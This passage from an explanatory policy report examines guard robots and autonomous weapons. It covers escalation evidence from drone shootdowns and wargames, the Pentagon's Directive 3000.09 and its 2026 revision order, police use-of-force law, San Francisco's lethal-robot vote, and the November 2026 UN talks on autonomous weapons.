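Canning's main idea, a different way to limit what an armed robot may attack, grew out of a meeting at Dahlgren, Virginia, on 23 September 2003. Canning (2009) writes in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* that engineers invited Navy and Pentagon lawyers to discuss what it would take to build robots that decide for themselves when to fire.

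Canning and Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, report that the Navy's lawyers would require a human in the loop for a robot designed to target people, but might let a robot use its weapons autonomously if it was designed to target the "bow" or the "arrow" rather than the "archer". Canning turned this into a rule that machines should target machines and people should target people. The robot would find an enemy's weapon, warn him that it was about to destroy the weapon and give him a chance to drop it. If commanders wanted to attack a person, an operator would take control.

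Cost was part of Canning's motive. He complained that the existing rules in effect "welded" an operator to each armed robot, which made large numbers of them too expensive. He also had precedents in Phalanx and Patriot, which aim at missiles and aircraft, and in CAPTOR, a naval mine that listened for submarines and ignored surface ships.

The idea is easiest to accept when the weapon is a missile in flight, and harder when it is a rifle, which is usually in somebody's hands. Canning and Dabringer describe Canning's "dream machine", which would walk up to an enemy soldier, take his rifle and saw it in half. Failing that, they suggest driving him away from his weapon with Active Denial, a beam that painfully heats the skin. But Canning admits in his presentation that a soldier who kept hold of his rifle might die when it is destroyed.

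Aiming at a weapon also fails to protect people if the machine misidentifies its target. The Patriot system killed three allied airmen in 2003 when its software mistook their aircraft for missiles. If a robot at the depot mistook the mechanic's pipe for a weapon, sawing it up would destroy only the pipe, but shooting at it would probably kill him.

An unarmed sentry is an object and may be a military objective, so an enemy who followed a broad version of Canning's rule could send machines to destroy it without a person approving each attack. That result is awkward, but still better than sending the machines after the guard. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Canning's advice on drawing fire, because although stopping an incoming grenade means hitting the weapon, destroying the source of rifle fire will often mean hitting the person firing.

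*Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, starts from a similar distinction and proposes making it binding. It argues for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but says that even this would not address every concern about such weapons. Canning's limit is only a design choice. His robots would have a dial that a later commander could use to change their level of autonomy.

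### Whether the loss of a machine leads to fighting

Past drone losses provide some evidence on the claim that a robot's loss draws people into fighting. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) recounts that in October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

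The most famous case came on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk near the Iranian coast. The large surveillance drone had cost about $130 million. President Trump said that having nobody aboard made "a big, big difference", and the United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that because the aircraft was a drone, its loss did not start a wider war.

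That is probably right, but the loss of an uncrewed aircraft still nearly led to many deaths. Trump wrote the next day that he had called off air strikes ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him about 150 people would die. An Iranian commander said his forces could also have hit an American aircraft with 35 people aboard and had chosen not to. Both sides seem to have cared a good deal about whether anyone was on board.

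Lin-Greenberg ran the same invented crisis several times to compare responses to the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft, because a single crisis can't show both. He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams to play American military planners. In the scenario, an enemy state had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally. Four teams learned that it was an unarmed Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed aircraft whose four crew members had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

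| Recommendation | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Sending forces to the crash site | 1, only if easy | 2 |

The three teams that urged strikes were the three that had lost a crew. If three of the seven teams would have urged strikes whatever the type of aircraft, the chance of this exact match was 1 in 35, so luck is an unlikely explanation even with so few teams. The players' remarks also suggest that the type of aircraft mattered. One of the drone teams agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator", and another player suggested sending the enemy a bill.

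The games could not separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of the four deaths that came with it. Lin-Greenberg separated them in a survey of 158 American officers, who read about a similar incident and chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited air strike. Some read that the pilot had died, and others that he had been captured or rescued. On average, officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

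The drone teams still wanted to respond to the loss. One wanted fighter jets to escort later drones and threatened to use force if another was shot down. Another wanted a higher alert level and another reconnaissance flight, and a third wanted a show of force near the disputed area. The escorts are the most worrying response for anyone who buys robots to keep people out of danger, because they would send pilots to the area where the drone was hit.

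All the players were Americans planning for a fictional crisis, and they regarded the Predator as fairly disposable. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could bring a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones. An army that has replaced most of its border guards with sentries might be in that position after a single night of heavy losses.

### More attacks, each less likely to spread

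If the loss of a machine draws little retaliation, the other side has less reason to leave it alone. Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame in which this happened. In Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk on his later book, he describes a moral hazard in which leaders who risk no lives may start confrontations more readily, so confrontations become more frequent but most are less intense. Space Daily quotes his statement that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder".

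The amount of fighting an unmanned guard post leads to depends on how often the enemy attacks it and how likely each attack is to lead to fighting. Suppose an attack on an unmanned post is a tenth as likely to lead to fighting as an attack on a post with soldiers in it. The owner then faces half as much fighting as before if the enemy attacks the unmanned post five times as often, and 50 percent more if the enemy attacks it fifteen times as often. Nobody has measured either number for ground sentries.

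*Predators or plowshares* is more pessimistic about unmanned systems in general, arguing that they lower the threshold of conflict because they leave countries less time to work out whether an attack is under way and how to respond. This argument applies better to fast armed drones than to a report-only sentry, which stays on its own side of the fence and gives its owner earlier warning.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which players used artificial intelligence and autonomous systems in a conflict. The players set the systems to different levels of autonomy to signal their resolve. Replacing crewed systems with unmanned ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally, but crewed systems might still deter an enemy better. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

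RAND calls the work exploratory, and one game cannot show how often such escalation would happen, but the result is relevant to whether a sentry should have automatic defences. A report-only robot that comes under fire alerts a person, who can wait before responding, whereas a robot that shoots back by itself may have killed someone before either government knows about the first shot. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at recognising signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

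Recent experience fits the milder pattern. In September 2025, Polish and Dutch jets shot down several of the Russian drones that had entered Poland. Poland called for talks with its NATO allies, and the alliance sent more aircraft east, but Russia did not retaliate. The case is better evidence of how a country responds to losing drones over foreign territory than of how it would respond if someone destroyed its sentries at home.

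A ground sentry can draw people into the fighting more directly than a drone, because its loss leaves part of the perimeter unguarded. Someone has to watch that section and replace the robot, perhaps while the attackers are still nearby. Soldiers may also go out to rescue the robot. Canning and Dabringer cite reports of troops taking excessive risks under fire to save robots from destruction, and Cooney and colleagues describe soldiers who gave robots names, medals and funerals. A commander can forbid anyone to fetch a robot under fire, ideally before soldiers become attached to it.

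### Attacks on guard robots in civilian life

Outside war, people attack robots for many reasons, and often for none they could explain. Cooney and colleagues collect examples. A man in Moscow beat a robot with a baseball bat while it pleaded for help, people in San Francisco kicked delivery robots on the pavement, and a drunk assaulted one of Knightscope's security robots. Vandals destroyed HitchBOT, which depended on strangers to carry it across the United States. Children obstructed and kicked a robot called Robovie when their parents were not around, and researchers later reduced the risk by planning the robot's route to avoid children.

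These people damaged someone else's property. None of them had joined a war, and their targets were not military objectives. The owner can call the police, claim on insurance or sue, and the robot's recording may be the best evidence. The attack gives the owner no new reason to arm the next robot.

In 2013, police in Waverly, Ohio, sent robots into a house during a standoff, and the man inside shot one of them. The authorities charged him with vandalism, even though he had used a gun. He would have faced a far more serious charge if he had shot a police officer. An enemy soldier who shot an army's sentry in wartime, by contrast, would have committed no crime.

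## Who may decide under military, police and international rules

Different rules govern who may decide to use force on a military base, on a city street and in a war, so a robot that is lawful in one setting may be unlawful in another.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

If the depot belongs to the US Army, the main rule for its robot is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a first version from 2012. The directive requires that commanders and operators of a weapon with autonomous functions be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever the weapon uses force.

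The directive does not require a human in the loop, although people often read it that way. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop, so a gun with a human on the loop counts as autonomous. The military may build and use such weapons if they meet the directive's conditions.

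How much human judgement is required depends largely on the meaning of "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling each shot by hand. On that reading, a ship's crew exercises judgement when it switches Phalanx to automatic.

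Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons, partly because it does not define an appropriate level of judgement. The complaint is fair, since the phrase could describe an operator who studies every picture or a colonel who signed an order a month earlier. America's allies are no more precise. The Cove quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

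The directive's more concrete rules require a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. A sentry gun with permission to fire in one sector for one minute would have to stop when the minute ended. The controls must also show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Such controls might have helped the Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 and so caused a missile to launch.

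### Which armed sentries need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them the second. The officials check, among other things, whether the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

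The first exemption from this review covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The machine may find and track a person, suggest him as a target and time the shot, provided the operator decides whether to select him. A sentry with a human in the loop qualifies only if it has no mode intended for autonomous operation. The Super aEgis II, the South Korean turret with three modes, would need the review even if every customer kept it in the approval mode. That seems right, because the owner can change the mode in seconds.

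Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend a fixed site against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The site must have people in it, and the targets must be materiel, the military's word for equipment. The exemption fits C-RAM, the land version of Phalanx, which shoots at incoming rockets and mortar rounds, but not a gun that fires at people, however closely the operator watches. The 2012 version similarly excluded selecting humans as targets.

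The distinction between materiel and people protects people less than it appears to, because vehicles count as materiel and usually have drivers. A supervised gun that fired at a truck racing towards the depot might qualify for the exemption, although the driver would probably die. If he got out and continued on foot, the same gun would need senior approval before it could fire at him by itself.

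The 2023 version also exempts supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles against materiel. A supervised gun could therefore protect the patrol robot from an attacking drone without the review, but the exemption would not cover using the gun against a person throwing stones.

The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link would qualify because it acts on equipment and works without physical impact, unlike a bullet. The exemption would not cover a stun device, which is meant for use on people.

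| Equipment on the sentry | How the directive classes it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, radio and loudspeaker only | Unarmed platform, outside the directive | No |
| Gun, with each target approved and no automatic mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Gun with an automatic mode that nobody uses | Autonomous | Yes |
| Supervised gun that fires at incoming rockets to defend a staffed base | Autonomous | No |
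| Supervised gun that fires at people | Autonomous | Yes |
| Stun device, with each target approved and no automatic mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Stun device that fires at people by itself | Autonomous | Yes |
| Jammer that disables drones by itself | Autonomous | No |

A less-lethal weapon therefore needs the same approval as a lethal one when its target is a person. If the depot robot shocked people without an operator's permission, it would need approval from the same three officials as a robot with a machine gun. The US Navy's ROBART III could fire its compressed-air gun by itself once an operator had authorised it to fire. It would probably have needed their approval too if the Navy had tried to put it into service under today's rules.

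An exempt weapon must still pass tests and a legal review, and its design must allow for human judgement. Outsiders can do little to check how strictly officials apply these requirements. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review.

The directive also leaves open who decides whether to shoot at the man by the shed. In peacetime, that depends on the Pentagon's separate rules for armed guards, which mostly allow deadly force only to prevent death or serious injury. There are a few exceptions for property that could be used to kill many people if stolen, such as explosives. The guard may have more freedom to shoot when protecting an ammunition store than a shed full of tools, but she or her commander must still make the judgement.

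### The report-only sentry and the gun it serves

A report-only sentry falls outside Directive 3000.09 because it is unarmed. The directive contains no rule on who should set the sentry's alarm threshold, even though the threshold determines which intruders the sentry reports to a guard.

Recent policy also calls for only light review of sensors. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to shorten the approval process for supplying troops with counter-drone defences. According to Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should review each weapon within ten days of getting the information they need, and non-weapon equipment, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. Light review is reasonable for a camera that calls a guard, since its worst mistakes are missing someone or wasting the guard's time.

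It is less reasonable if the camera directs a gun. In the Air Force's REDCAR demonstration, an unarmed patrol robot worked with an armed vehicle. If the armed vehicle fired automatically at whatever the patrol robot labelled an intruder, the robot would in effect be choosing the targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Officials could achieve the same result under the present directive by reviewing the two vehicles and their software as one weapon. But they would first have to notice that the vehicles were connected, and a later software update could create that connection.

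### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for faster use of AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It ordered the secretary of war, the administration's title for the defense secretary, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version was public by early December, so the 2023 text remained the published policy.

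The memorandum gives a few hints about what a new version might contain. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A sentry with a human either on or in the loop would satisfy that definition. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April gives a similar hint, since it describes AI that initiates actions under human monitoring.

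The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Some robot makers forbid customers to use their machines to hurt people. Under the memorandum, a maker could not enforce that ban on the army by shutting off the robots remotely.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said the department maintains in the 2023 directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This misdescribes the directive, which expressly provides for weapons that select and engage targets without further input. The official may have meant that a person always switches the weapon on, which would be a much weaker promise.

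Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, attributes part of the problem to the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". Congress may settle some of this through a bill, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, that would define appropriate levels of human judgement. A definition in law would be harder for a defense secretary to change than a directive, which the department can reissue on its own.

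### What police must judge on a city street

Now suppose a city police force owns the robot, and the man is climbing the fence behind a hardware shop. International standards mainly require that any force used on him be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would achieve a lawful aim, and proportionate, meaning that the likely harm is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents. UN principles adopted in 1990 add that police may intentionally use firearms to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

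If the man is holding a crowbar over a shop assistant's head, using a stun device could pass both tests. If he is walking away with a drill, it probably fails them, since police can follow him or identify him from the robot's video. In both cases the robot detects the same thing, a person with a tool where he should not be. The tests depend on what he is about to do and on what else the police could try, so somebody has to apply them just before force is used. A standing instruction to shock anyone who ignores three warnings would mean applying them in advance to people the police have never seen, including a deaf man who cannot hear the warnings.

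The UN human rights office's 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons applies the same principles to irritants, stun devices and impact rounds. To follow them, an officer operating a robot remotely needs a clear enough view to judge the threat and must be able to stop using force. Police must also get medical help to anyone they injure, so a stun-equipped robot should not patrol alone in a district that no officer can reach quickly.

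In 2016, two UN special rapporteurs, Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns, recommended banning autonomous weapons without meaningful human control from the policing of assemblies, and using great caution with remotely controlled force. In 2020, the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against people at an assembly if those weapons can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. The committee's wording leaves unclear whether police may use a robot that can only stun.

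American courts judge police force mainly under the US Constitution, which they read as requiring that force be reasonable. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a case that resembles the scene at the fence, a Memphis police officer had shot Edward Garner, a 15-year-old who was climbing a fence at night to escape after a burglary. The officer was reasonably sure Garner was unarmed. The Supreme Court held that police may not use deadly force merely to stop a suspect from escaping, and need good reason to believe that he poses a serious threat to them or others. The officer had seen Garner's face and hands by flashlight, so better sensors would not have changed the ruling.

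State laws can be more permissive about less-lethal force. In 2015 North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones but let police arm them with Tasers and pepper spray, although the original bill had banned all weapons. Courts would still have to judge each use. A private owner has less freedom than the police, because the rule against spring guns still limits any force used to protect property.

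### San Francisco's vote on lethal robots

In 2022, a California law required police forces to get approval for their military-style equipment, so San Francisco had to write a policy for its police robots. The department had 17 robots, a dozen of which worked, and used them mostly to inspect bombs and look into dangerous places. None carried a gun. The proposed policy would have let officers use a robot to kill if someone's life was in imminent danger and that danger outweighed any other option. The police said they might attach an explosive charge to a robot, as officers in Dallas had done in 2016.

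On 29 November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three. The board had added a condition that officers first try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not work, and it let only a few of the highest-ranking officers authorise the robot's use. After a week of protests, the board reversed itself on 6 December, banning lethal use for the time being and sending the question back to a committee.

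Under San Francisco's proposal, an officer would have steered the robot and set off the charge with a commander's permission, so humans would have made the decisions throughout. The dispute was over whether police should have the option to kill from a distance at all. Supporters could point to Dallas, where more people might have died in further attempts to reach the gunman. Opponents feared that written permission would lead police to routinely use a tactic that had been improvised in desperation.

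Using a bomb also makes proportionality harder to satisfy. An officer can fire one bullet and stop, but an explosion can hurt anyone nearby, including a hostage in the next room. If a robot can get close enough to place a bomb, it can often deliver a telephone or a camera first. A commander would have to explain why these had failed or could not work.

### What changes in an armed conflict

If war reaches the depot, a guard may shoot at an enemy soldier because he is a combatant, even if he is only walking towards the fence. She no longer has to establish that he is about to kill someone, but she must still establish who he is. The heat sensor is little help in determining either his identity or his intentions.

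The law of war makes people responsible for judging whether a target may be attacked. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful. If they doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions.

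These duties do not require a human in the loop. An operator who approves each shot can check the person on her screen, whereas a commander who lets the gun fire automatically decides in advance for everyone who will enter the area. He could perhaps do that lawfully for a short time, on ground he knows to be empty of civilians, with someone watching for enemies who surrender. He could hardly do so at a depot where mechanics come and go at night.

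### Why an army may shoot a raider but not use pepper spray

The rules on less-lethal force differ between policing and war. A guard in wartime may lawfully shoot an enemy raider dead but may not use pepper spray to stop him. Riot-control agents are chemicals, such as tear gas, that quickly irritate or disable people and whose effects soon wear off. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and binds nearly every state, forbids their use "as a method of warfare" but allows it for law enforcement, including riot control.

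One reason is that soldiers who see a cloud drifting towards them cannot tell tear gas from nerve gas. If they assume it is nerve gas, they may retaliate with something deadlier than tear gas. In the First World War, armies used irritants before Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915. Police run much less risk of starting such an exchange because crowds don't have nerve gas.

Armies have also used irritants to make killing easier. In Vietnam, American forces used tear gas to drive fighters out of tunnels and bunkers so that other weapons could reach them. A complete ban on using irritants in combat is also easier to check than a rule that depends on what the soldiers meant to do next.

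At the depot, the purpose of the force matters more than whether soldiers or police use it. A robot that sprays enemy raiders with a riot-control agent is using the chemical to fight. If hungry villagers riot at the gate, the guards could argue that they are enforcing the law, even during a nearby war. The United States reads the permission more broadly than many other countries. A 1975 executive order allows its forces, with the president's approval, to use riot-control agents in some defensive situations in war, for example when an enemy hides behind civilians.

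Stun devices and sponge-tipped bullets contain no such chemical, so the convention does not apply to them. A buyer who wanted a single less-lethal robot for both peace and war would therefore have a legal reason to choose electric shocks over pepper gel, even though the shocks are not necessarily safer for the person who receives them.

### The UN talks of November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for 13 years, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as mines and banned blinding lasers in 1995. The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules.

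After overnight talks, the conference decided on the morning of 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. It left open whether the instrument will be legally binding. According to Anews, the group of government experts drafting it may recommend making it a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but conceded that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

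Russia did the most to stop a stronger decision. It blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The difference between "negotiate" and "elaborate" matters because diplomats who negotiate normally expect to end with a treaty. The United States also opposed binding rules, as did Israel, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The US government has long argued that the existing law of war covers these weapons.

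About 100 states wanted a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as states that pressed for negotiations lasting only one year. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol, although Ukraine is at war and both sides use drones heavily.

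The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and that restricts the rest. It pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations. That is about five in six UN members. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority despite objections, but any one of the CCW's 128 states can hold up a decision there.

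Treaty supporters could therefore move the talks elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty negotiated this way could be stricter because the objectors would not take part, but it would not bind them. Russia, the United States and Israel joined neither ban. A weak agreement that covers the main makers of armed robots may change more than a strict one they ignore, though it could also help them justify what they already do.

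### Whether new rules would reach a guard robot

According to a UN transcript of a 2026 preparatory meeting, the group of experts had reached consensus on a set of elements for an instrument, without prejudging its legal nature. A working text that the group discussed in 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks.

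A report-only sentry falls outside that description because it has no weapon. A sentry that waits for an operator to approve each target would probably fall outside it too, although states could dispute this if the operator approves every request in two seconds. A gun that fires by itself would be covered even if somebody watches it, unless the final wording defines watching as intervention.

The new rules may not cover robots that only subdue people. A stun device is a weapon and can engage a target, but the talks concern "lethal" systems. Some governments have wanted to drop that word because whether a weapon kills depends partly on how people use it. If negotiators keep the word and read it strictly, an army could put an automatic stun device on its fence without breaking the rules. The ban that the Red Cross recommended in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons would cover such a device,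 because it applies to those that use force against people, with no exception for force that is unlikely to kill.

A binding protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) might not apply to policing, because the convention covers armed conflicts, including civil wars, but excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A police force could still buy a robot that an army had promised not to use, unless national law or human rights law prohibited it.

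### What the United States and China said about human control

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same month as the Geneva conference. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account of the talks, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

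Both phrases give a sentry's designer wide discretion. For example, a commander who switches on an automatic gun at dusk has been involved in the decision to use it. In the UN talks, China has proposed banning only a narrow class of weapons that, among other features, cannot be stopped once they have started. By that standard, a gun with a stop button is under human control even if it fires before the guard can reach the button.
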